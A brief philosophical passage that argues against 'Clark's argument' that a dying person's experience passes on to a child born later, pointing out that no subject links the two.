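Clark's argument doesn't establish a jump. Suppose the woman dies on the operating table and a child is born in Lima a week later. She never experiences her own absence, and neither does the child. Both statements would be just as true if the child had been born a century earlier, and the first would be true even if nobody were ever born again, so they can't connect her to the child. Billions of other people would be having experiences when she died, and nothing would make any one of them her successor. Clark concedes that "there is no 'one' who survives". The seamless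 join that a patient notices after a successful operation doesn't show that one subject lasted throughout, either.
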